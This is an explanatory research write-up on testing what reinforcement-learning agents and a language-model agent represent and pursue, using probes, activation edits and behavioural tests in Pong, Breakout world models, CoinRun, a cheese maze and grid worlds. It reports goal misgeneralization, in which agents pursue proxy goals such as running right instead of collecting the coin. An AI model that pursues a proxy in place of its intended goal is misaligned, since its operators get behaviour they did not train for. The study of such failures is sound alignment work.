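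A high score after refitting shows only that the ball's height is decodable. If the agent still moves towards the opponent's paddle whenever the ball and that paddle are at different heights, it is using something other than the ball's height to choose its moves, even though the ball's height is available to it.

### Pushing activations along a probe direction

A researcher can also leave the game alone and change the activations. The weights of a regression probe, $\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b$, define a direction of length one, $\hat{w} = w / \lVert w \rVert$. The edit is

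$$h' = h + \alpha \hat{w}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the push. Putting $h'$ into the probe gives

$$w \cdot h' + b = \hat{y} + \alpha \lVert w \rVert$$

If $\lVert w \rVert$ is 4, moving the probe's estimate of the ball's position 20 rows down the screen requires $\alpha = 5$. The later layers then compute an action from $h'$ as usual.

The researcher chose the edit to change the probe's output, so only the agent's behaviour provides evidence, and the researcher should predict beforehand how it will change. Suppose the agent's paddle is at 100 and the ball at 90, measured down from the top of the screen, so the agent moves up. If the edit changes the probe's output for the ball to 110, an agent that uses the edited direction as the ball's vertical position should move down. A switch to another action, such as standing still, would count against the prediction.

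Large pushes in any direction can disrupt a network, so the researcher also needs edits of the same size along random directions. In a space with $d$ dimensions, a random direction $u$ of length one has almost no overlap with $\hat{w}$:

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[(u \cdot \hat{w})^2\right]} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}$$

With 256 activations, this is 1/16. A random push with $\alpha = 5$ therefore typically changes the probe's reading by just over 1 row instead of 20, though it moves the activations the same distance. If the agent switches from up to down in 60% of frames after the probe edit and in 55% after random ones, most of the effect comes from disturbing the activations in general. In the experiments on hidden automata, edits to two of five agents trained on reward alone worked no better than random ones. In Sokoban, random vectors often diverted the agent too.

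Language research offers a more extreme case. The removal method of Elazar and colleagues fits a probe, deletes its direction from the activations and repeats this until no linear probe can find the property. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) reports that removing one property this way lowered BERT's accuracy at predicting words from 57.0% to 17.0%. The random version of the same procedure lowered it even further, to 9.2%, so the drop to 17.0% doesn't show that BERT relied on the property. With LEACE, a method that changes the activations much less, accuracy fell to 48.2% after targeted removal and stayed at 56.5% after random removal, so the property did matter, but far less than the first result suggested.

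Random directions can be a weak comparison. Activations usually vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others, and a random direction may have no effect on the later layers. Researchers can run a stricter comparison by pushing the activations along the direction of a probe for another label, such as the score. If this moves the agent's paddle as often as the ball edit does, the effect isn't specific to the ball.

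### Edits that no real frame would produce

A direction that is good for reading a quantity may be poor for changing it. Suppose one unit outputs the ball's height plus the brightness of the screen, and a second unit outputs the brightness alone. The best probe for the height subtracts the second unit from the first, with weights $(1, -1)$. An edit along this direction that raises the probe's reading by 20 adds 10 to the first unit and subtracts 10 from the second. In the real game, raising the ball by 20 rows would add 20 to the first unit and leave the second unchanged. The edit therefore makes only half the intended change to the first unit and wrongly changes the brightness unit, a combination the later layers may never have received.

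With a simulator, a researcher can instead measure how moving the ball changes the network's activations. They save the game, record the activations, move only the ball, and record the activations again. Adding the whole difference between the two recordings to the original activations would just reproduce the edited game, so the informative test is to add only a small part of it, along a few directions, and check whether the behaviour changes in the same way.

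Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, applied this idea to a network that predicts the motion of two colliding discs. The network has a memory of 192 numbers. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the simulator twice from the same history, once normally and once with a change to one disc's horizontal or vertical velocity.
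2. Record the difference between the network's two memory states, and use many such differences to find a few directions that capture most of them.
3. Fit a formula that takes the current state of the discs and the requested change in velocity, and returns how far to push along each direction.
4. On new cases, apply the push once, let the network predict the next 12 steps without any further observations, and compare the result with what the simulator says would have happened.

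Liu and Chen needed at least four directions to meet the criteria they had fixed in advance. The predicted motion had to follow the simulator's altered course, and follow it more closely than with no edit, a random edit or an edit meant for a different target. Edits to velocity passed, but edits to position failed the tests for specificity, so a simple edit cannot always control a quantity that a probe can read. Liu and Chen trained their main networks on both altered and ordinary trajectories, which made the edited futures closer to the training data. A game-playing agent trained only on normal play would probably be harder to edit cleanly.

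### The world models IRIS and DIAMOND

Zhang's study of two Atari world models includes edits along probe directions, which its abstract presents as evidence that the models use the information the probes decode. One model, IRIS, turns each picture into 16 tokens from a learned list of 512 image codes, and a transformer predicts the next tokens. The other, DIAMOND, starts from a noisy image and removes the noise in a few steps to produce the next frame. *Diffusion for World Modeling* (2024), which introduced DIAMOND, uses three steps per frame.

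For Breakout, the best linear probes had these R² values:

| Activations | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.9994 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.0000 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.9989 |
| Random model | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 |

Raw pixels are enough to decode the paddle's position, and the models' lead over the baselines on the ball is probably smaller than it looks because the baselines overfit. Within IRIS, the image tokenizer already reaches 0.83, and the transformer raises this only to 0.85. The vertical position can be only partly decoded, and using a small neural network as the probe barely helps (0.59 for IRIS and 0.63 for DIAMOND).

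For the edits, Zhang pushed the activations of IRIS's sixth transformer layer along the probe directions and measured how much the predicted tokens changed. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

where $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the probabilities of token $k$ before and after the edit. In Breakout, the correlation between the size of the push, $|\alpha|$, and the divergence was about 0.97 for the ball's two coordinates and for the paddle. Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations.

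A correlation of 0.97 is also what one would expect from almost any direction. The divergence is zero when there is no push and can never be negative, so it has its minimum at $\alpha = 0$. Near a minimum, a smooth function grows with the square of the distance:

$$D \approx c_u \, \alpha^2$$

The constant $c_u$ depends on the direction $u$ but does not affect the correlation. For push sizes spread evenly from zero upwards, the correlation between $|\alpha|$ and $\alpha^2$ is $\sqrt{15/16}$, or 0.97. A random direction would therefore give about the same correlation, as long as it had any effect and the pushes were small enough for the approximation to hold.

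The reported changes are small. At $\alpha = 40$, the divergence was 0.002 for the ball and 0.033 for the paddle. If the model had been choosing between two equally likely tokens, these divergences would correspond to shifts from 50:50 to about 53:47 for the ball and about 63:37 for the paddle.

The paper reports no edits along random directions and links to no code that might contain them. Without that comparison, the correlation shows only that edits along the probe directions have some effect on the later layers, not that they affect the prediction more than edits along other directions would. The divergence also doesn't measure the direction of the change, so it would be just as high if a push meant to move the ball to the right made the model predict a ball further left, or no ball at all. Zhang acknowledges that pushing along a single direction is a coarse method. Liu and Chen cite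 the study as evidence that edits can alter predictions, but not as evidence that they produce the intended future.

Zhang also suggests that IRIS relies more on the paddle than on the ball, because the paddle edits changed the prediction about 16 times as much. But pushes of equal length do not correspond to equal movements, because the probe's reading changes by $\alpha \lVert w \rVert$ and $\lVert w \rVert$ differs between probes. The same push might correspond to 40 pixels of paddle movement and 5 pixels of ball movement. A fair comparison would change both readings by the same number of pixels. Even then, the paddle could affect more of the 16 tokens because it is wider than the ball.

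IRIS would allow a much better test because it can turn predicted tokens back into a picture. A researcher could try to shift the ball 8 pixels to the right, generate the next frame, and measure whether the ball shifted by that amount while the paddle and bricks stayed in place. Repeating the measurements after random pushes would show how often this happens by chance.

The score display in Breakout suggests that some labels could fail such a test. Zhang's probes recover the score from every transformer layer of IRIS with an R² above 0.99. But when a version of IRIS generated a sequence of Breakout frames in the DIAMOND study, the score and the bricks changed inconsistently from one frame to the next. The results don't contradict each other, because the two studies trained separate copies of the model and the probes read activations from real frames. They do show that near-perfect decoding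 from real frames doesn't guarantee that the model will update the quantity correctly in the frames it generates.

### When a second copy takes over

An agent may use the information a probe decodes even if editing that information doesn't change the agent's behavior. Suppose two groups of units encode the ball's height, the probe reads one group, and the agent acts on the other. Edits to the first group will have no effect, although the agent uses the ball's height. The second copy can also come from another frame. A transformer such as IRIS can attend to earlier frames, which still show the ball in its old place, and an agent with a memory receives a new observation at the next step that shows the true position again. Liu and Chen avoided this problem by giving the network no new observations after the edit, and the researchers who redirected the Sokoban agent repeated their edits at every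 step.

Deleting information has the same weakness. A method that removes everything a linear probe can find may leave a nonlinear version that later layers could use. After deleting a property, the researcher should therefore also fit a nonlinear probe and check whether later layers have reconstructed the property.

Ravichander and colleagues argue that a network doesn't need a property for a task if it performs just as well without it. The network may still use the property whenever it is available. In Pong, a researcher might delete the ball's height from the activations and find that the agent still wins, because it can rely on the opponent's paddle instead. Deleting the ball's height while the opponent stands still would remove both sources. If the agent copes with either change alone but loses when the researcher combines them, it can use either the ball or the paddle when the other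 is missing, and neither test alone would have revealed that it uses the ball.

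## What does a probe score say about an agent's goals?

An agent that uses an object's position may be trying to reach the object or to avoid it. In CoinRun, a platform game from the Procgen set, the player starts at the left end of a level and has to get past monsters and lava to reach a coin. An agent that reliably collects the coin must keep track of the monsters too, so a probe may decode the positions of both equally well. An agent that simply runs to the right may also represent the coin without seeking it, for example because the coin marks the end of every training level.

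Bayes' rule shows how far a successful probe should change our minds. Let $S$ be the hypothesis that the agent seeks the coin, $R$ the hypothesis that it merely goes right, and $D$ the finding that a probe decodes the coin's position:

$$\frac{P(S \mid D)}{P(R \mid D)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(R)} \times \frac{P(D \mid S)}{P(D \mid R)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a probe can decode the coin in 90% of coin-seeking agents and 80% of agents that just go right. The ratio is then 0.90/0.80 = 1.125. If we thought both hypotheses equally likely beforehand, a successful probe raises the probability that the agent seeks the coin from 50% to only 53%. A failed probe would be more informative, because its ratio is 0.10/0.20 = 0.5, which lowers the probability to 33%.

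A more accurate probe doesn't solve the problem. If a probe can reach an R² of 0.99 on both kinds of agent, we can't use that score to distinguish them any better than a low one.

### Definitions of a goal

So far, a goal has been the outcome that an agent's behaviour keeps bringing about when circumstances change. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar idea precise. They compare two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the sequence of states and actions in an episode. Either the agent was pursuing some reward function $R$, or it was a "device" that followed a fixed rule $d$ without aiming at anything:

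$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\, \eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\, \eta(d)$$

Here $\eta$ is the probability of each reward function or rule before the trajectory is observed. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when, in a new environment, the agent explanation fits better but the agent earns little of the intended reward.

Langosco and colleagues tried this in a small grid world. When they moved the goal, one policy walked to the goal's old position, and the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that this policy was pursuing a goal. The method gave a probability of only 0.07 for another policy, which had memorised a single route and got stuck when it started somewhere else. The researchers acknowledge that larger environments have far too many reward functions and rules to add up.

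Other researchers define a goal as an internal state that causes an agent's behaviour, which a probe could in principle find. If a goal is instead a pattern in behaviour, a probe can only provide evidence about what the agent will do.

### CoinRun with the coin moved

Langosco and colleagues trained PPO agents on CoinRun levels in which the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. Collecting the coin gave the only reward, 10, and ended the episode. The researchers then put the coin in random places the agent could reach. The agents still handled obstacles competently, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward during training, and the agents had learned something closer to "go right".

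Agents missed the coin much less often when it was in a random place in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicates the main result and adds that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level also learned to collect coins elsewhere.

Reaching the coin is weak evidence that an agent seeks it, because an agent that runs to the right will reach some coins by accident. In a follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The standard agent may have done better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. If a coin-seeking agent would succeed in 95% of these levels (an invented figure), one success favors coin-seeking over the baseline by a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.555, or about 1.7. Levels with the coin well off the usual route would distinguish coin-seeking from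 running to the right much faster.

Langosco and colleagues also examined the agent's critic. In 950 images from different stages of a level, the critic's estimate of future reward was highest at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. The critic had apparently learned to value reaching the wall, while the policy had learned to go right. A researcher who decoded the critic's estimate and took it for the agent's goal would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

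These experiments used no probes. Because the researchers knew the coin's position, they could build edited test levels that separated goals that had coincided in training. The agent's behaviour in those levels showed which goal fitted best. But behaviour alone cannot show whether an agent detects the coin and ignores it or fails to detect it.

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studied when a CoinRun agent should ask a supervisor for help. With methods based on its internal state, the agent asked only after it had made mistakes. Further investigation suggested that this state did not represent the coin at all.

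If most agents that merely go right are like this, the invented figure of 80% is far too high. If the figure were 20%, a successful probe for the coin would have a likelihood ratio of 4.5 and would raise the probability of coin-seeking from 50% to 82%. Researchers can measure these percentages. They could reward some agents for collecting coins in random places and others for reaching the right end, confirm from the agents' behaviour that they learned these goals, and fit the same probe to all of them.

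### Changing an agent's pull towards cheese

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in a maze. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies the behaviour and activations of one of these agents. During its training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5-by-5 area in the top right corner.

The researchers first ran the agent in about 5,000 mazes with the cheese elsewhere. Each maze had a fork where the path to the cheese separated from the path to the corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of the mazes, which is therefore the accuracy of always guessing "cheese". A logistic regression raised the accuracy to 82.4% using three distances: the distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, and the path distance from the fork to the cheese. The straight-line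 distance from the fork to the cheese helped predict the outcome even after controlling for the path distance. Neither "seeks cheese" nor "seeks the corner" therefore describes the agent in every maze.

Mini and colleagues looked for where the network represents the cheese by moving the cheese around the maze and watching a layer about halfway through the network. The layer has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations that corresponds roughly to the maze. In 11 of the channels, the active spot moved with the cheese. They picked these channels by eye instead of fitting a probe, but the cheese's known position served the same purpose as a simulator label.

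They then replaced the activations in the 11 channels with activations from a different maze. When the cheese was in a different place in that maze, the agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases. When the cheese was in the same place, the move changed in only 11%. The difference shows that the channels affect the agent's choice mainly through what they encode about the cheese's position.

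Mini and colleagues could redirect the agent by setting a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high positive value. The agent often walked to the corresponding place in the maze and ignored the real cheese. If the agent had been avoiding cheese, the same edit should have driven it away from that place. The direction of the effect is therefore the main evidence that the agent was seeking cheese, and a probe score cannot provide it.

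The control was far from complete. The researchers measured it with the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along a path:

$$\left(\prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right)^{1/n}$$

In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Over a path of ten moves, these values give the agent only about a 1% and 3% chance, respectively, of walking straight to the target. Placing real cheese at the target worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also carry information about the cheese.

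Another edit used the difference between the layer's activations with and without cheese:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(h_{\text{cheese}} - h_{\text{no cheese}})$$

With $\alpha = -1$, the agent became much less likely to turn towards the cheese, but with $\alpha = +1$ its behaviour hardly changed. Adding a similar vector for the top right corner drew the agent to the corner, while subtracting it had no effect.

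Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network, so the edit may have changed what the agent detects rather than how strongly cheese attracts it. A probe on later layers could help separate these explanations. If the probe could still decode the cheese's position after the edit, but the cheese no longer attracted the agent, a change in what the agent pursues would be more plausible.

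### What training history predicts

Bayes' rule also needs a prior probability for each goal, and an agent's training history can help supply it. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents to reach an object with a particular colour and shape in an 8-by-8 maze. Some agents trained on one goal object and others on two in succession. The researchers then tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair, and recorded which object the agent reached first.

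For each agent, they gave every object $A$ a score $s_A$ and modelled the choice as

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Agents were this consistent even though training had not rewarded consistency across pairs. Agents generally paid more attention to shape than to colour. They also continued to favour features of their first goal after training on a second.

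Brown and Young model how such preferences form. In a simplified version, an object's value is the sum of the weights of its features, and training raises the weights of the goal's features equally until the goal's value reaches a target. Suppose the target is 4, all weights start at 0, and the agent trains first on a blue cross and then on a red cross:

| | Blue | Red | Cross | Value of blue cross | Value of red cross |
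|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After training on the blue cross | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| After training on the red cross | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The agent learns less in the second stage because it already values crosses. In this example, the agent ends up choosing the blue cross over the red one 73% of the time, although only the red one brought a reward in the latest stage.

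The full model allows some features to be easier to learn than others and training on one feature to affect the value of another. It has 57 parameters, shared across all 298 agents in the extended dataset. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one training stage, it predicted the preferences of agents with two stages better than the alternatives they tried. However, a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well. Each training sequence produced only one agent, and all the agents used the same algorithm and similar mazes.

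The method needs no access to activations. A probe-based claim about an agent's goal should predict the agent's choices at least as well as its training history does.

### Goals that the experimenter assigns

If the experimenter assigns the agent's goal, the simulator can store it as a probe label. If the agent also observes the goal, decoding it proves little, because a probe on the raw observation would decode it too. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) studied a case where the goal is hidden.

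In their grid world, expert agents visited coloured squares in a prescribed order. A transformer learned to predict each expert's next action and observation from the episode so far, without being given the order. The researchers knew which of four subgoals the expert was pursuing at each step. Each subgoal was to visit two particular colours in succession.

Linear probes identified the current subgoal about 30% of the time in the early layers and about 50% from the middle of the six-layer network onwards. Guessing among four equally common subgoals would be right 25% of the time. Some errors are unavoidable because an expert's first moves often fit several subgoals. The probes became more confident in the correct subgoal as an episode went on.

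To test whether the subgoals could also control behaviour, Kobayashi and colleagues froze the transformer and trained a separate matrix $U_g$ for each subgoal $g$. It changes the activations at one layer by

$$h' = h + U_g h$$

The researchers then applied these matrices in the order that a new task required. The model had a high success rate on sequences of subgoals that were longer than those in training and in new orders. The edits worked best in the middle of the network, although probes could also decode the subgoals well in most later layers. As with the Sokoban agent's plans, the best layer for decoding was not always the best layer for control.

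The probes decoded the subgoals of the experts whose behaviour the transformer was predicting. Someone who watches a person walk towards a shop can infer where they are going without wanting to go there too. The edits add evidence about the transformer's own actions, but the researchers chose which subgoal to switch on. Neither result identifies a goal that the transformer pursues regardless of which expert it is imitating.

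### A language model's map of a grid

When an agent learns its goal from reward, no simulator variable holds that goal. A label for the agent's overall goal would also be the same in every frame, so a probe fitted to one agent would have no variation to fit. But researchers can decode how the agent represents its situation and check whether its actions would serve a particular goal in that situation.

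Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, did this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. The model receives the grid as text, along with an instruction to reach the goal square. It was not trained from scratch on the game, so the results may not carry over to agents like those in CoinRun.

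The researchers recorded the model's activations at the end of the prompt, just before it began to reason. Their probes received these activations and the coordinates of a square, and predicted what was there, such as a wall, open floor or the goal. On 11-by-11 grids, a small neural network was right 75.7% of the time and a linear probe only 39.1%. The neural network found 83% to 99% of the goal squares, depending on grid size, but it often labelled neighbouring squares as the goal too, so the resulting maps were blurry. It was less reliable on walls.

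Arghal and colleagues then worked out the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with the model's moves. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the true grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map. The researchers conclude that many of the model's errors come from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

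That conclusion is plausible, but the numbers support it only weakly. The true grid accounts for the moves better than the decoded map does. On average across the five grid sizes, 86.9% of moves are optimal on the true grid. The 57.9% figure also needs a baseline. In open areas, two of the four possible moves often bring the agent closer to the goal, so many wrong moves would look optimal by chance on a map with the goal in a random place. When the researchers allowed several candidate positions for the agent and the goal, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the true grid. Some of this increase is automatic, because adding candidates can only increase the number of moves that count as optimal.

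The researchers also used a two-layer transformer probe to try to decode the model's next ten moves. The probe predicted all ten at once, so it couldn't use earlier predictions to make later ones. It got the next move right in 41.5% of cases before the model reasoned and 66.49% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing. Before the model reasoned, the probe got the first five moves all right in 7.3% of cases and the first seven in 3.8%. Random guessing would achieve about 0.1% and 0.006%, but it is an easy baseline to beat because an agent in a corridor often repeats the same move. A fairer baseline would predict only the most common sequences.

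Reasoning made the near future easier to decode but made the wider situation harder to decode, with the accuracy of the decoded maps falling from 75% to 60%. Activations from before reasoning also gave better predictions beyond four moves. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's representations towards its next action.

Editing the model's activations gave little support for the claim that it acts on the decoded map. The researchers replaced activations with those from a grid where the agent or goal was elsewhere. This affected the model's choice only when they edited all layers at once, at the tokens for the grid or just before the action. Editing single layers at the kind of token from which the probes had read the map had no effect. The map may still matter, since other tokens hold copies of the same information, but the experiment doesn't show that it does.

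A behavioural test revealed a possible rival goal. When the grid contained a key but no door, the model picked up the useless key in 17% of episodes, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. The model may have learned from its training text that keys matter in games. Nobody could have predicted this preference from a map that correctly shows both the key and the goal square.

### The argument that goals are not encoded

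Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure objectively whether a system has a goal, from its behaviour or from its internal states. They make three points that bear on probes:

- Different networks can pursue the same goal in different ways, and even one network may contain several mechanisms for it.
- The environment partly defines a goal. A mouse may be searching for cheese although all it detects is something yellow.
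- Any goal has more specific versions. A mouse may want any cheese, this particular cheese, or cheese only if it can eat it now.

Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained linear and nonlinear probes to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. Once there were enough networks for a reliable test, the probes did no better than chance. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded.

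The result says little about probes on activations, because very different weights can compute exactly the same function. Take a linear network with a hidden layer, whose output is $W_2 W_1 x$. For any invertible matrix $A$,

$$(W_2 A^{-1})(A W_1)\,x = W_2 W_1 x$$

If $A$ reverses every sign, all the weights change sign and the network still gives the same answers. A linear probe on the weights would then receive opposite inputs for two networks that compute the same function. Trained networks that start from random weights are about equally likely to end up in either form, so the probe cannot do better than chance. A nonlinear probe could learn to multiply the weights, but 1,000 examples may not be enough.

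This explanation applies only if the networks had a hidden layer. Without one, their weights would directly determine the boundary between the classes, and the failure would be more surprising. Either way, a simpler test is to give all the networks the same inputs and compare their outputs. If the outputs differ between tasks, we can tell from them which task a network has learned. Otherwise, the networks behave identically on those inputs, and it's unclear in what sense their goals differ.

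An activation probe is also usually fitted to one network, where each unit keeps its role from frame to frame. Mini and colleagues only had to find the channels where the cheese appeared in the maze agent they were studying. The experiment is more relevant to a universal goal detector, which would have to recognise the same goal in networks it hadn't seen. Even if it read activations, it would have to cope with different arrangements of the units.

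The point about the environment is correct, and it explains why probes need behavioural tests. In another maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line was given a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. During training, the goals "find something yellow" and "find a line" had led to the same behaviour. The test distinguished them without anyone having to identify how the network represents its goal.

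More specific versions of a goal are harder to deal with, because no finite set of levels can rule them all out. The best reply is to accept this and claim only that one goal from a stated list predicts the agent's behaviour better than the others in a stated range of situations. Other researchers can test that claim and could find it false. Rajcic and Søgaard would probably not object, since they accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful tools if researchers state the assumptions. They also recommend observing agents in realistic simulations.

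### A procedure for testing goals

The following steps use a CoinRun agent as the example.

1. **List the rival goals.** They might be "get the coin", "go right" and "reach the wall". Anything that regularly accompanied the reward in training is a candidate. The list says nothing about the agent yet, but later steps can only decide between goals that are on it.

2. **Find labels that separate them.** The simulator stores the positions of the coin, the agent and the wall. In the training levels, the coin and the wall are always together, so the researcher has to collect frames in which they are apart. This step shows which of the goals the simulator's labels can distinguish.

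3. **Build levels where the goals conflict, and run the agent.** *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls these "distinguishing levels" and also scores agents on the rival goal and in ordinary levels. An agent that earns little of the intended reward but does well on both of these checks is still competent and is probably pursuing the rival goal. An agent that fails everywhere may just be incapable. This step shows which listed goal best fits the agent's behaviour in these levels.

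4. **Probe the activations on frames from these levels.** With the usual baselines, a high score shows that the information is available to the agent. A low score counts against any goal that requires the information, provided that a supervised network can extract it from the same frames and a nonlinear probe fails too. Neither result identifies the goal by itself.

5. **Intervene.** The researcher moves the coin in the game, or moves its decoded position in the activations, and runs control edits of the same size. If the agent follows the coin, the coin is a target. If it moves away, the coin is something to avoid, and if nothing changes, the agent may be ignoring the coin or using another copy of the information. This step shows how the decoded quantity affects the agent's choices in the situations tested.

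6. **Predict behaviour in new levels.** The researcher writes down what each rival goal predicts before running the agent, and compares the results with a simple baseline such as always guessing the most common choice. Suppose an agent that seeks the coin would turn left at a certain kind of fork 90% of the time and an agent that goes right would do so 10% of the time (again, invented numbers). Three left turns in three independent levels then favour coin-seeking by a factor of 9³, or 729, compared with 1.125 for the successful probe. This step supports a claim about the agent's goal in levels of the kind tested. The maze agent, which went for the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others, shows why the new levels have to vary widely before the claim can cover more than that.
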